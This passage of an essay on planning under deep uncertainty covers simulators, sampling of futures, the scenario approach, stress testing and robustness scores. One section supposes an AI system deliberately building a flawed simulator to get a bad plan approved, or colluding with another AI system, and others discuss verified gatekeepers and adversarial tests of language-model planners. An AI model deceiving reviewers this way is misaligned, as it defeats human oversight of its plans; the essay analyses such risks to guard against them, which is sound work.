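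This seems the best available reply to the model-land critique, but a sound explanation of one mechanism does not show how large the effect will be or whether another mechanism will cancel it. A person who must accept or reject a plan usually needs to know both. Elder and colleagues admit that their principles are idealistic and that decision makers often want straightforward recommendations on short timelines.

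### What nobody wrote into the model

Elder and colleagues imagine a person in a room with a red button and a number on a distant screen. Each press adds one to the number. On leaving, the person sees rows of other rooms with red buttons and has to predict the number after strangers have pressed an unknown selection of them. The experiment in the first room was sound, but its result isn't enough to make that prediction.

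Uncertainties left out of a model still affect the outcome. Elder and colleagues calculate that with just 15 independent, normally distributed uncertainties, the odds are about even that at least one will land more than two standard deviations from its expected value. A modeller who includes only five of the 15, however thoroughly they are explored, leaves out ten that could also take extreme values.

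One partial defence is to add disruption on purpose. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, works with a table of scores for how strongly each of 15 factors in an energy transition pushes the others in one direction or another. He compares four kinds of run:

- runs with one unusually strong shock in a single year
- runs in alternative "worlds", each with its own table and level of shocks
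- runs that redraw the scores at random around the original estimates, more widely as time passes
- runs with ordinary random shocks only

With redrawn scores, 2.8% of 500 runs ended in high emissions, compared with zero or nearly zero in the other kinds of run. Ross warns that 2.8% is not a real-world probability, and that the gap does not measure the effect of uncertain structure alone because the kinds of run differ in several ways. The scores came from AI-simulated expert panels, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. It also does not address missing factors. The runs can reveal surprising combinations of the 15 factors in the model, but not factors the model omits.

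Analysts can also push an input until the plan fails, without asking what would push it that far. Moallemi and colleagues describe a related search for small changes that seriously harm a plan, which researchers have applied to competition between European container ports. For the town, an analyst might cut the flow into the reservoir by 10%, then 20%, until the taps run dry. If that happens at 35%, the figure holds whether the cause is drought, a burst tunnel or a court ruling in favour of farmers upstream, so the model doesn't need to include the cause. But this only works for surprises that act through a quantity in the model. If the town's main employer closes and nobody can pay for the reservoir, a model without finances will not show the problem.

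A forecasting model that runs in real time can at least give a warning. Thompson and Smith's forecasting systems show a "purple light" when users should not interpret the output in the usual way, for example because the model has entered conditions for which there is no data. Spare capacity works without any warning. A second pump, a cash reserve or a link to a neighbouring town's supply helps in emergencies that nobody listed. Somebody has to pay for it, though, and decide how much is enough without a probability to base the decision on. It also has to be the right kind of reserve. The town that built for 1,400 and needed 415 would have had no use for a third pump, and would have been better off keeping some of its money unspent.

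## Where a trusted simulator would come from

Every run in an RDM analysis uses a simulator, so an outside reviewer needs to know who wrote it and what reason there is to trust it.

Modellers have roughly three ways to test a simulator. They can check whether it reproduces history, or test its components separately, for example by comparing a simulated pump with measurements from the real one. They can also fit the model without the data on a deliberate change, such as a new price or rule, and then see whether it predicts what followed.

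The last test is the most relevant to a plan, because a plan is also a deliberate change. Suppose the town from the earlier sections has raised its water price three times, always in a wet year, and demand fell by 8% each time. One modeller attributes the fall to the price, and another to the rain, because people water their gardens less. Both models reproduce the record. But if an AI system proposes raising the price to get through droughts, the plan works in the first model and fails in the second. A price rise in a dry year would help to decide between the models, provided neither modeller had already used it for fitting.

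Simulators can come from at least five kinds of source, which differ in how many of these tests they allow.

| Source | Cost | Best suited to | Tests available | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that institutions maintain | Very high to build, low to reuse | Rivers, power grids, national economies | All three, where records are long | Conditions or policies outside the record |
| Small models built with stakeholders | Low | Local problems with little data | Participants' judgement, some component tests | Omits what nobody in the room mentioned |
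| Code written by AI | Very low, plus the checking | Problems that people can describe fully | Software tests, and history if there are data | Bugs, and gaps in the description |
| People played by language models | Low per simulated person | Reactions to prices, rules and messages | Comparison with surveys and experiments | Right answers from memory, too little variety |
| World models learned from data | High | Games, robots, anything with many quick trials | Prediction of unseen data, experiments | Errors that accumulate, or appear outside the data |

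### Old models and quick ones

Agencies that manage rivers or power grids often have a model that their engineers have used for decades, as the US Bureau of Reclamation does for the Colorado River. People trust such a model partly because of its record and partly because people have argued about its results. When a city and the farmers upstream both depend on those results, each side has a reason to look for errors that favour the other. A long dispute can therefore test the model more thoroughly than the modellers would have.

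However, opponents have less reason to look for errors that affect them all equally. The central banks' models that left out the financial sector had strong institutions behind them. The record also covers only policies that people have tried, so a plan to run the reservoirs in an entirely new way would take even a well-tested model outside the conditions it was tested in.

Many decision makers can't afford a model of this kind. Lempert has called for research on "RDM-lite", ways to build simple models quickly from expert judgement and workshops with the people a decision affects. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) explain that these workshops still take a lot of work. Participants describe the problem in ordinary language, which may be ambiguous or incomplete, and researchers have to turn their descriptions into equations that accommodate different views of the problem.

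The participants can then check whether the model behaves as they expect, but this mostly tests whether it matches what they already think. If they all believe that the town's aquifer refills every winter, it will refill every winter in the model too. A small model's advantage is that a reviewer can read every equation, or ask someone else to rebuild the model from its description.

### Code written by AI

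AI systems have greatly reduced the work of writing the code. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, reproduced a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The copy could be compared with the existing toolkit, but a new simulator has no original to compare it with.

Pei and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, which they chose partly for its speed, could write small simulators for planning under deep uncertainty. The language model turns a description of the problem into a specification, adds the viewpoints of different parties, combines these into one specification and writes it as a Python program. At each step, researchers look for mistakes and ask for corrections until the result passes. They ran this procedure four times on each of three cases.

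The first case was the *lake problem*, a standard exercise in which a town earns money from activities that pollute a lake. The level of pollution, X, changes each year:

next year's X = X + a + X^q/(1 + X^q) − bX + ε

Here a is the town's pollution, ε is natural pollution, bX is the amount the lake removes, and the fraction is the amount it recycles into the water. The damage becomes irreversible above the threshold where recycling equals removal. With the researchers' test values of q = 2 and b = 0.42, the threshold is at X ≈ 0.54, where both terms are about 0.23. A simulator that put the threshold too high would make plans that ruin the lake look safe.

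In the run the researchers describe in detail, the first program failed to find the correct threshold because it searched in the wrong range. It also generated the random natural pollution incorrectly and looked for an uncertain input among the constants. Tests of individual functions exposed the errors, and three follow-up prompts fixed them.

The second case was an electricity market in which five producers bid to supply power. In the researchers' description, the market accepts in full every bid at or below the final price. The program instead accepted only part of the last bid when producers offered more than buyers needed, and a test of the market rules caught the discrepancy. Real markets often do accept only part of the last bid, so the program may have been closer to practice than the description. The researchers were testing whether the program matched their description, and both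 cases were hypothetical, so there was no real lake or market to check against.

For the third case, the researchers gave the model a short account of the same market that left out many details. Its first specification contained, on average, 8 of the 29 components they were looking for, compared with 28 when it had the full description. They needed an average of 4.5 correcting prompts to complete it, compared with 0.8 for the full description. They could supply the missing parts because they had a list of them, which someone with a new problem would not have.

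Stronger models will probably make fewer coding errors, but they cannot reliably guess facts that nobody gave them. They may also guess too freely. The researchers avoided ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, a slower version, partly because it kept adding components that were not in the description.

### Simulated people and learned worlds

Many plans depend on how people will react. Robalino and Lempert represented these reactions with a formula. A modeller can instead ask a language model to play each person. For example, the modeller could describe a farmer with 40 hectares and a bank loan, announce a new water price and record the answer. This costs far less than a survey and can cover reactions that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

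Researchers can compare a language model's answers with the results of real surveys and experiments. But the model's training text may include the published results, so a correct answer may come from memory. A fair test needs results that were published after the model was trained or never published.

A simulator can match real people on average and still be seriously wrong. In the carrots and sticks study, the case for a subsidy depended partly on how widely preferences varied. If simulated people were more alike than real ones, the simulator would be biased towards the tax alone. Uncertainty is also harder to explore with simulated people. Robalino and Lempert could raise an agent's dislike of risk from low to high, but a modeller who rewords the description of a farmer can't easily tell how much of the plausible range the new wording covers.

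A program can learn a *world model* from data, without formulas from the modeller, by learning to predict a system's next state from records of earlier states and actions. Engineers can also combine formulas with learning from data. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, although nobody had proved a limit on the error.

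A town can't check its simulator by trying out a fifty-year water plan, as a robot can by playing thousands of rallies. Small errors also accumulate when a model predicts each year from its own prediction of the year before. An error that adds 1% a year compounds to 64% after 50 years.

A good record can also be weaker evidence than people expect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of inferring, from a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, that a self-driving car probably fails less than once per million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of such a record, so it would take about three million clean miles to be 95% sure that the car fails less often than that. The same arithmetic applies to a simulator's record of correct predictions. The paper adds that the car's record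 may stop being a guide if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

### When one system writes both plan and simulator

An AI system that can write a plan can also write a simulator to test it, which might save a reviewer time. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a rule from safety engineering that if two components each fail at most once in n cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. So if 1 plan in 100 has a fatal flaw, and the simulator independently misses 1 flaw in 100, only 1 plan in 10,000 is both flawed and approved. The rate could be higher when the same system writes both, because the failures may not be independent.

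Without independence, the calculation has to be:

chance of approving a flawed plan = chance of a flaw × chance that the simulator misses it, given that it is there

Suppose that 30% of the AI system's fatal flaws come from a mistaken assumption that it also builds into the simulator. The simulator misses all of these and 1% of the rest, 30.7% in total. About 1 plan in 326 is then both flawed and approved, roughly thirty times as many as there would be without the shared mistake. For example, the system might assume that the town's aquifer refills in 5 years when it really takes 50. Its plan relies on wells during droughts, and its simulator wrongly shows them refilling between droughts. Analysts can vary rainfall, prices and population over thousands of futures without finding the flaw. An AI system trying to get a bad plan approved could produce the same result on purpose.

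Having a different author write the simulator removes that motive, unless the two systems collude. It also catches many mistakes. A second programmer is unlikely to search for the lake's threshold in the same wrong range. But two authors can still share an assumption. Language models from different companies, for example, may share one because they were trained on much of the same text.

Two authors can also start from the same incomplete description. Pei and colleagues' short account of the electricity market left out the penalty a wind producer pays for failing to deliver promised power. In their test settings, output averages 300 megawatt-hours (MWh) an hour, with a standard deviation of 100, and the highest penalty is $140 for each missing MWh. If the market price is $50 and the market accepts the bid, the producer's expected hourly income is as follows.

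| Promised supply | Simulator without the penalty | Simulator with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 300 MWh | $15,000 | about $9,400 |
| 500 MWh | $25,000 | a loss of about $3,100 |

An AI planner working from the short account would recommend promising 500 MWh, and a simulator that another company's AI wrote from the same account would confirm the advice. Having separate authors does not help, because the error is in the account they both used.

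Separate evidence helps. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that detects objects with lidar (which measures distance with lasers), cameras and radar, which might fail independently. These sensors depend on different physical effects, so fog that interferes with one may not interfere with another. For the town, a hydrologist's pumping test of the aquifer would provide similar independent evidence. A model that an agency built before the AI system existed is also useful because its errors can't have come from the planner, although a capable planner might still find and exploit them.

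### A formal model of the world

David Dalrymple, joint lead author of the 2024 paper, had proposed a much larger simulator in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), which he published under the name davidad. AI systems would use scientific data and human ideas to write formal descriptions of many parts of the world, and people would review these much as programmers review code. To help find mistakes, some of the AI systems would look for events that are possible in the model but would surprise a person. Others would search for plans. A mathematically verified checker would then have to establish that a plan stayed within limits people had set, before the people it affected decided whether to go ahead.

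The model would use sets of probabilities where nobody can justify a single one. In the town's choice between imports and recycling, if the chance of the climate drying is known only to be between 0.2 and 0.6, the guaranteed score is 52 for imports and 64 for recycling. A proof would cover every future the model allows, while RDM tests only a sample.

The proposal depends on several hypotheses, including that a model can describe the critical parts of the world accurately enough while people still understand it as well as they understand existing science. Dalrymple admits that this is speculative. He points to MuZero, a program that plays Go by planning inside a learned world model, but nobody trained that model to make sense to people. He expects people to discover any false hypothesis before they deploy anything.

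Critics doubt that proving something about a model establishes enough about the world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that any guarantee will concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of reality. He notes that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered its software, not the landing. A commenter replied that physicists have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday matter. Even if they do, particle physics would do little to help a modeller predict how farmers will respond to a water price. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time identifying specific threats.

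*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 49. Engineers can also monitor the system as it runs and switch to a more cautious backup when the data don't match the model.

This answers part of the objection. To cover both the exponential and the straight-line model of the town's demand, a formal model could give a range of 391 to 1,330 for demand in year 50. To guarantee enough water, the town must then build for 1,330, and at least two thirds of that capacity will stand idle if the straight line is right. If demand levels off at 292, which neither modeller considered, even this wide range is wrong. Monitoring works well for a robot that can stop, but a town can't switch to a backup after it has built the wrong dam.

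The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has backed this work with £59 million through a programme that Dalrymple first directed. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could run systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for *gatekeepers*, verified checks through which powerful AI would have to act. By late 2025, general AI models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to gain, without the programme's help, many of the abilities it was about to fund. ARIA therefore stopped selecting a team for specialised machine learning, as he explained in its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

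The agency moved £18 million from that work to tools for formal modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme will end in late 2027. Ammann now directs it, with Dalrymple as technical adviser, and wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

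Cybersecurity suits the method because a program is already a formal object, so a model of it can be nearly identical to the program itself. Ammann points to seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. In work closer to ordinary planning, one team in the programme interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

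Models of climate, epidemics and whole economies are a later goal. Ammann expects that verification of these models may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check might reveal that two parts of an epidemic model count the same patients differently, but it could not show that the infection rate they share is wrong.

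## Choosing the futures and covering rare disasters

Even a good simulator can reveal a plan's failures only in the futures that analysts test. They first give each uncertain input a range. For the town, rainfall might change by −25% to +10%, and imported water might cost one to three times today's price. The analysts then choose combinations of values from those ranges to simulate.

In a *grid*, analysts choose a few evenly spaced values of each input and run the model on every combination. With ten values each, three inputs need 1,000 runs and 15 inputs need 10^15, so a fine grid is practical only for the few inputs that analysts already know to be important.

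For longer lists of inputs, most analysts use a *Latin hypercube* sample. For 400 runs, they divide the range of every input into 400 equal intervals, take one value from each interval, and combine the values of different inputs at random. If only three of 15 inputs turn out to matter, the sample still contains 400 different values of each of those three, whereas a grid would repeat the same few. In *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) used a Latin hypercube sample to study where more greenery would reduce stress among people in Copenhagen.

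Torres Lahoz and colleagues also give a rule of thumb for how many runs to make:

J = n^(1/k)

With n runs and k inputs, J = n^(1/k) is the number of values per input in a full grid of the same size. The suggested minimum for J, described as a subjective judgement, is between 1.5 and 3. A sample that sounds large can still be very thin. For 15 inputs, 400 runs give a J of 1.49, and a J of 3 would take more than 14 million runs.

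Analysts can also search for futures that differ as much as possible from one another, as Robalino and Lempert did to get their 1,611.

### Four hundred versions of a river

Ranges are not enough for an input such as a river's flow over the next 34 years, because the order of the years matters. Ten dry years in a row can empty a reservoir that ten scattered dry years would not. Hydrologists therefore generate whole sequences of flows. In the past they tried to make these sequences statistically equivalent to the historical record, according to *Quantifying and Classifying Streamflow Ensembles Using a Broad Range of Metrics* by Salehabadi, Tarboton and colleagues. That makes sense only if the future climate resembles the past one.

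The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains how the agency chose 400 sequences from five sources to test new operating rules for the Colorado River's reservoirs.

| Source of the flows | Sequences used | Share of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| The record for 1988–2023, resampled | 36 | 9% |
| Climate-model projections | 64 | 16% |
| Observed flows, with a drying trend and larger swings added | 100 | 25% |
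| A reconstructed drought of 1576–1600, reshuffled | 50 of 100 | 12.5% |
| Older climate projections, put in wet and dry orders from the reconstructed record | 150 of 5,600 | 37.5% |

The agency kept all 200 sequences from the first three sources and chose the other 200 to fill gaps. It described every sequence with 13 statistics, such as the flow in its driest year and its wettest five-year period. The *Kennard–Stone algorithm* then repeatedly added the sequence farthest from those already chosen.

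Before taking the last 150, the agency removed 996 very wet sequences because it suspected they exaggerated high flows and did not want them to make the whole ensemble wetter. In the final set, average flow ranges from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year, and about half the sequences are drier than the 1988–2024 average.

### The likelihoods inside an ensemble

RDM is supposed to leave judgements of likelihood until the end, but removing 996 sequences as dubious and setting the shares in the table are both judgements of likelihood made at the start. If someone reports that a plan fails in 30% of the 400 futures, a return of the sixteenth-century drought carries one eighth of the weight in that figure. That weight comes from the decision to take 50 sequences, and the Bureau of Reclamation does not claim that the drought has a one-in-eight chance of returning. An algorithm that seeks out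 unusual sequences also fills the set with extremes, which helps to find failures but makes their percentage harder to interpret. Reporting the failures separately for each source would at least show readers where a percentage comes from.

The range that analysts sample also affects how often a plan fails. Suppose the town's plan fails whenever rainfall drops by more than 20%. If analysts sample drops evenly between 0 and 25%, the plan fails in a fifth of futures. If they sample evenly between 0 and 40%, the same plan fails in half.

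Even when analysts agree on a range, their results can depend on which quantity they sample evenly. Suppose everyone accepts that the town's aquifer takes between 5 and 50 years to refill. Analysts who sample the number of years evenly will find that refilling takes longer than 25 years in 56% of futures. Analysts who sample the refill rate evenly, from a fiftieth to a fifth of the aquifer a year, will find that it takes longer than 25 years in only 11%, though neither group has made any claim about likelihood.

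Analysts also usually sample inputs independently, which amounts to assuming, for example, that drought doesn't make imported water more expensive. Julianne Quinn and colleagues raise these objections in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* They argue that assumptions about ranges and correlations can change which factors seem most important, and therefore which policies seem most robust. Eos, an earth science news magazine, reported that the team simulated how drought would affect hundreds of water rights holders in the Upper Colorado River Basin. The DMDU Society's *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020) explains that the researchers compared three ways of framing water scarcity, based on the historical record, climate change and reconstructions of the distant past.

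Analysts should repeat their tests with different input ranges and correlations, and make clear that the share of futures in which a plan fails depends on these assumptions.

### How easily a sample misses a disaster

Suppose that the town's plan fails only when the drought, the price of imports and the length of a pump failure are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. If analysts sample the three independently, the failures fill

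0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of the space, or one future in a thousand. Each random draw misses that corner with probability 0.999. If p is the share of the space that the failures fill, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)^n.

| Futures tested | Chance of missing the corner entirely | Upper limit on the failing share if no run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 67% | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
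| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |

A Latin hypercube hardly helps to cover rare combinations of bad values. With 400 runs, it guarantees that drought, price and pump failure are each in their worst tenth in 40 futures. But it combines these values at random, so on average only 0.4 futures have all three in the worst tenth, and the chance of having no such future is still about 67%. A grid with ten values of each of these inputs would be certain to include one, but only if the analyst knew which three of the 15 inputs to put on it.

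The last column of the table comes from the *rule of three*. If a plan passes all n random tests, then with 95% confidence it fails in at most about 3/n of the space. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p, the share of the space where the plan fails, gives about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The previous section used the same arithmetic for the self-driving car's clean miles.

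Unlike the car's miles, which came from real roads, the town's futures come from ranges that analysts chose, so the rule limits the share of *sampled* futures in which the plan fails, not the probability that it will fail in the world. A severe drought might also overload the pumps, and it might raise the price of imports because neighbouring towns would all want to buy water at once. If all three always reached their worst tenths together, the real chance of failure could be as high as one in ten, even though failures filled only a thousandth of the sampled space. The rule also doesn't cover anything outside the ranges or the model.

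The rule also requires independent draws. It does not apply to the Colorado sequences, which an algorithm chose for being different, or when a planner has already adjusted the plan to the test futures.

When simulators are slow, analysts are tempted to use fewer futures. *Subsampling and space-filling metrics to test ensemble size for robustness analysis* (2024) gives a way to check how much smaller ensembles affect the ranking of policies for the Colorado. The check is useful, but a ranking can remain stable while every ensemble misses the same rare disaster. Even 3,000 futures would on average contain only three failures in the town's corner, which is very little evidence about what causes them.

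### A guarantee for plans fitted to the sample

The rule of three applies to a plan that is already fixed. Analysts often use the futures they have drawn to choose the plan instead, looking for the cheapest one that works in all of them. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved a limit on how often such a plan will fail in new futures. Researchers call this method the *scenario approach*, where a "scenario" is a single draw.

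Suppose the town has only one decision to make, the size of its recycling plant, and builds one just big enough to cover the worst shortage in N random futures. The plant will be too small in more than a share ε of all futures only if none of the N draws came from the worst ε, and the chance of that is (1 − ε)^N. With 400 draws, there is a 1.8% chance that the plant is too small in more than 1% of futures.

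For a plan with d adjustable quantities, the limit is

chance that the plan fails in more than ε of futures ≤ Σ (N choose i) × ε^i × (1 − ε)^(N−i), with i running from 0 to d − 1

The right-hand side is the chance of getting fewer than d hits in N draws when each draw hits with probability ε. The number d appears because at most d of the futures determine the plan, meaning that removing any one of them would change the plan, and the rest act as tests that the plan passed.

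More adjustable quantities therefore require more futures. To keep the chance of choosing a plan that fails in more than 1% of futures to one in 100,000, the town must sample 1,146 futures if it can adjust one quantity and 2,942 if it can adjust ten. If the limit is 0.1%, the size of the corner in the town example, the town must sample 29,513 futures when it can adjust ten quantities.

The theorem has the following conditions:

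- The draws must be independent and come from one fixed distribution, although nobody needs to know what the distribution is.
- The problem must be *convex*, which means that a mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable and that a mixture never costs more than the same mixture of their costs.
- The plan must be the best one that satisfies all N futures, not one that somebody proposed on other grounds.

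Many real plans break the second condition. A dam or a desalination plant may each solve the town's problem, but half of each may not. A rule such as "start the pumps when the reservoir falls below 40%" can break it too. Researchers have extended the theory, and Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, describe a current version in which analysts solve the problem first, then count how many futures determined the solution. A smaller count gives a tighter limit. Counting is harder when the problem isn't convex, because a future that the plan passes with room to spare may still be one of those that determined it (*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, 2026).

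The guarantee also doesn't cover how bad the failures are or whether the simulator is right. Campi and Garatti note that the distribution may be a real probability or may express the relative importance someone gives to different cases. Under deep uncertainty it usually expresses relative importance, so "fails in at most 1% of futures" again means 1% of the futures as the analysts weighted them.

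### Looking for failures on purpose

Random draws rarely land in small corners, so analysts can use *importance sampling*, which draws more often from the conditions that worry them and then corrects for the oversampling. In the town example, they could take half the values of each of the three inputs from its worst tenth. A draw would then land in the corner with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, and 400 runs would contain about 50 failures instead of 0.4.

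Counted equally, those 50 failures would exaggerate how often the plan fails, so each is weighted by the ratio of its original probability to its new one, (0.1/0.5)³ = 0.008. The weighted share is 50 × 0.008 / 400 = 0.001, which is the failures' true share of the space.

The method depends on a good guess about where the plan fails. If the plan instead failed in an equally small region where none of the three inputs was in its worst tenth, the same 400 runs would miss that region 93% of the time, compared with 67% for ordinary sampling. Analysts who don't know which inputs matter can favour the worst tenth of all 15. They will still find the corner, but the weights will range from almost zero to nearly 7,000, so a few runs will dominate any estimate of the corner's size.

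Analysts can also use *optimisation* to search for the future in which the plan does worst. Suppose that increasing any one of the 15 inputs either always raises or always lowers the town's lowest reservoir level. Testing both ends of each input's range takes 30 runs and shows which end is harmful. A 31st run with all 15 inputs at their harmful ends then exposes the failure. Thirty-one random draws would find it about 3% of the time.

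This works because the reservoir gets lower as conditions approach the corner, so the search can follow the falling level. It would have no such trend to follow with a water treatment plant that works perfectly until it suddenly clogs. Optimisation also tends to return the most extreme combination the ranges allow, which people may dismiss as absurd. And if it finds nothing, the analyst has no equivalent of the rule of three for working out how much of the space might still contain a failure, because the runs were not random.

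*Adaptive stress testing* extends the search to sequences of events. An adversarial program changes conditions one step at a time and receives a reward when the system under test gets closer to failure. Researchers developed the method for aircraft collision-avoidance systems and have since used it on self-driving cars. The reward can include a penalty for unlikely disturbances, which steers the search toward plausible failures.

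*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) applied adaptive stress testing to language models that drive a simulated car on a highway. At each moment the model reads a description of the traffic and chooses whether to change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. The researchers froze the traffic at one moment and let the opponent change the description. The opponent could set the driving style to cautious or aggressive, hide up to three of the four kinds of information (position, speed, acceleration and lane), remove the worked examples, add noise, and shuffle the order of the details. These options give 2 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 possible descriptions.

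The search was a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries sequences of changes and devotes more runs to the promising ones. For each description it reached, the researchers asked the model for a decision five times. In one version of the test, the opponent earned a reward when the five answers disagreed, and in another when they led to bad driving.

Across 20 traffic situations, Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, gave at least three different answers to the same situation under about 60% of the descriptions tested. The figure was about 24% for Qwen 3.0, the most consistent of the three models in this part of the study. The models' decisions were often inconsistent, and a missing sensor reading or a change of wording could alter them.

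Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that searching 60 of the 240 descriptions is an efficient substitute for searching them all, since the share of inconsistent answers was about the same, roughly 45% on average. But a random quarter of the descriptions should also give about the same share, so these figures do not show that the opponent found inconsistent answers faster than random sampling would have. Guided search helps more when failures are rare, and here they were common.

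The study tested how planners respond to faulty information, not whether a finished plan holds up in the world. Testing the town's plan in the same way would require an opponent that controls the weather, prices and breakdowns in the simulator. Chakraborty and colleagues also had to write the list of possible changes by hand for every setting, and the search could only try changes on that list.

### Disasters written by language models

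A language model could suggest ideas missing from such a list. Soleimani (2025), in *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, asked language models for "severe but plausible" economic shocks to test investments. Each answer had to include an explanation and figures for growth, inflation and interest rates in one G7 country. There were 840 requests, covering every combination of 30 prompts, seven countries and four ways of supplying background information. In the main run, which used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, 627 scenarios passed a check for implausible or contradictory numbers.

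The generated scenarios were fairly mild. Their average shock to growth was −1.4 percentage points, compared with −3 in Soleimani's fixed imitation of the 2008–09 crisis. Soleimani also measured the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes for a mixed portfolio of shares, bonds and gold. In the worst generated scenario, this loss was 1.35 times the figure from market history since 2000, and in the 2008 crisis it was 2.07 times that figure.

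That comparison uses one formula for turning economic figures into losses. With another, in which markets are more volatile when inflation is higher, the *average* scenario was 2.7 to 3.0 times the baseline, above the 2008 crisis. The choice of formula therefore affected the size of the disaster more than the difference between an ordinary scenario and the worst one did.

Some of the mildness may come from the design. The prompt asked for plausible shocks, and the check marked down outliers, which would include rare disasters. Loosening the check would let in more extreme shocks but also more nonsense, the same trade-off the Bureau of Reclamation faced with its very wet sequences.

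The scenarios also depended heavily on the 30 prompts that Soleimani wrote by hand. Which prompt the language models received affected the losses more than anything except the choice of portfolio. Giving the models recent news or data on similar countries made little difference. The worst scenarios included virus outbreaks, collapsing commodity prices and spreading financial panic, all of which were already on his list.

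## Scoring robustness, and whether scores penalise ambitious plans

Running several plans through an ensemble gives analysts a long list of results for each plan. A *robustness measure* condenses each list into one score so that the plans can be compared. The best-scoring plan can depend on the measure, and several measures favour less ambitious plans.

Suppose the town is choosing between three plans for securing its water. The cautious plan repairs leaking pipes, and the middle plan adds a modest recycling plant. The ambitious plan builds a large plant and sells the surplus to neighbouring towns, which pays off only if the region keeps growing. The scores are invented and show net benefits in tens of millions of dollars.

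| Plan | Rapid growth | Steady growth | Slow growth | Shrinking town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Middle | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Ambitious | 14 | 12 | 2 | −6 |

### Six rules

In the formulas below, u(i,j) is again the score of plan i in future j, and n is the number of futures.

The statistician Abraham Wald's rule, also known as *maximin*, judges a plan by its worst result:

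W(i) = the lowest u(i,j) in any future

The plan with the highest W wins. The cautious plan never scores below 3, so Wald's rule picks it.

Leonard Savage's rule, *minimax regret*, judges a plan by its highest regret:

r(i,j) = (the best score of any plan in future j) − u(i,j)

S(i) = the highest r(i,j) in any future

Savage's rule is to choose the plan with the lowest S. The best scores in the four futures are 14, 12, 6 and 3, so the middle plan has regrets of 6, 5, 0 and 3, and its S is 6. The ambitious plan's S is 9, its regret if it builds a large plant and the town then shrinks. The cautious plan's S is 10, its regret if the town booms. The middle plan is therefore the choice under Savage's rule.

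The *Laplace rule* gives every future the same weight and takes the average:

L(i) = (u(i,1) + u(i,2) + … + u(i,n)) / n

The averages are 3.75 for the cautious plan, 5.25 for the middle plan and 5.5 for the ambitious plan, which wins narrowly.

Leonid Hurwicz's rule mixes a plan's best and worst results. The decision maker chooses a number α between 0, for complete pessimism, and 1, for complete optimism:

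H(i) = α × (highest u(i,j)) + (1 − α) × (lowest u(i,j))

The town should choose the cautious plan if its α is below 3/7 (about 0.43), the middle plan if α is between 3/7 and 0.5, and the ambitious plan if α is higher. A small difference in temperament can therefore change the choice. The software package *rapid.robustness.metrics* uses a default α of 0.5, at which the middle and ambitious plans tie.

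Other measures are *satisficing* ones, which ask only whether a result is good enough. The best known is the *domain criterion*, the share of futures in which a plan meets a threshold τ:

D(i) = (number of futures in which u(i,j) ≥ τ) / n

With a threshold of 3, the cautious plan passes in all four futures, the middle plan in three and the ambitious plan in two. With a threshold of 5, the cautious plan never passes and the middle plan does best, passing in three futures. With a threshold of 10, only the ambitious plan ever passes, in two futures. So any of the three plans can score best on this measure, depending on the threshold.

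Info-gap analysis, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed, also uses a threshold, but it scores a plan by its *robustness radius* around a best estimate of the future:

R(i) = the largest h for which plan i meets the threshold in every future within distance h of the best estimate

Suppose the town's best estimate is that rainfall will drop by 5%, and that anything from a 25% drop to a 10% rise is plausible. Plan A supplies enough water unless rainfall drops by more than 15%, so its radius is 10 percentage points. Plan B relies on a neighbouring town that must share its reservoir once rainfall has dropped by 14%. Plan B runs short when the drop is between 12% and 14%, so its radius is only 7 points. Info-gap analysis therefore ranks plan A higher. But plan B works over 33 of the 35 points in the plausible range, including drops of more than 15%, while plan A works over only 25.

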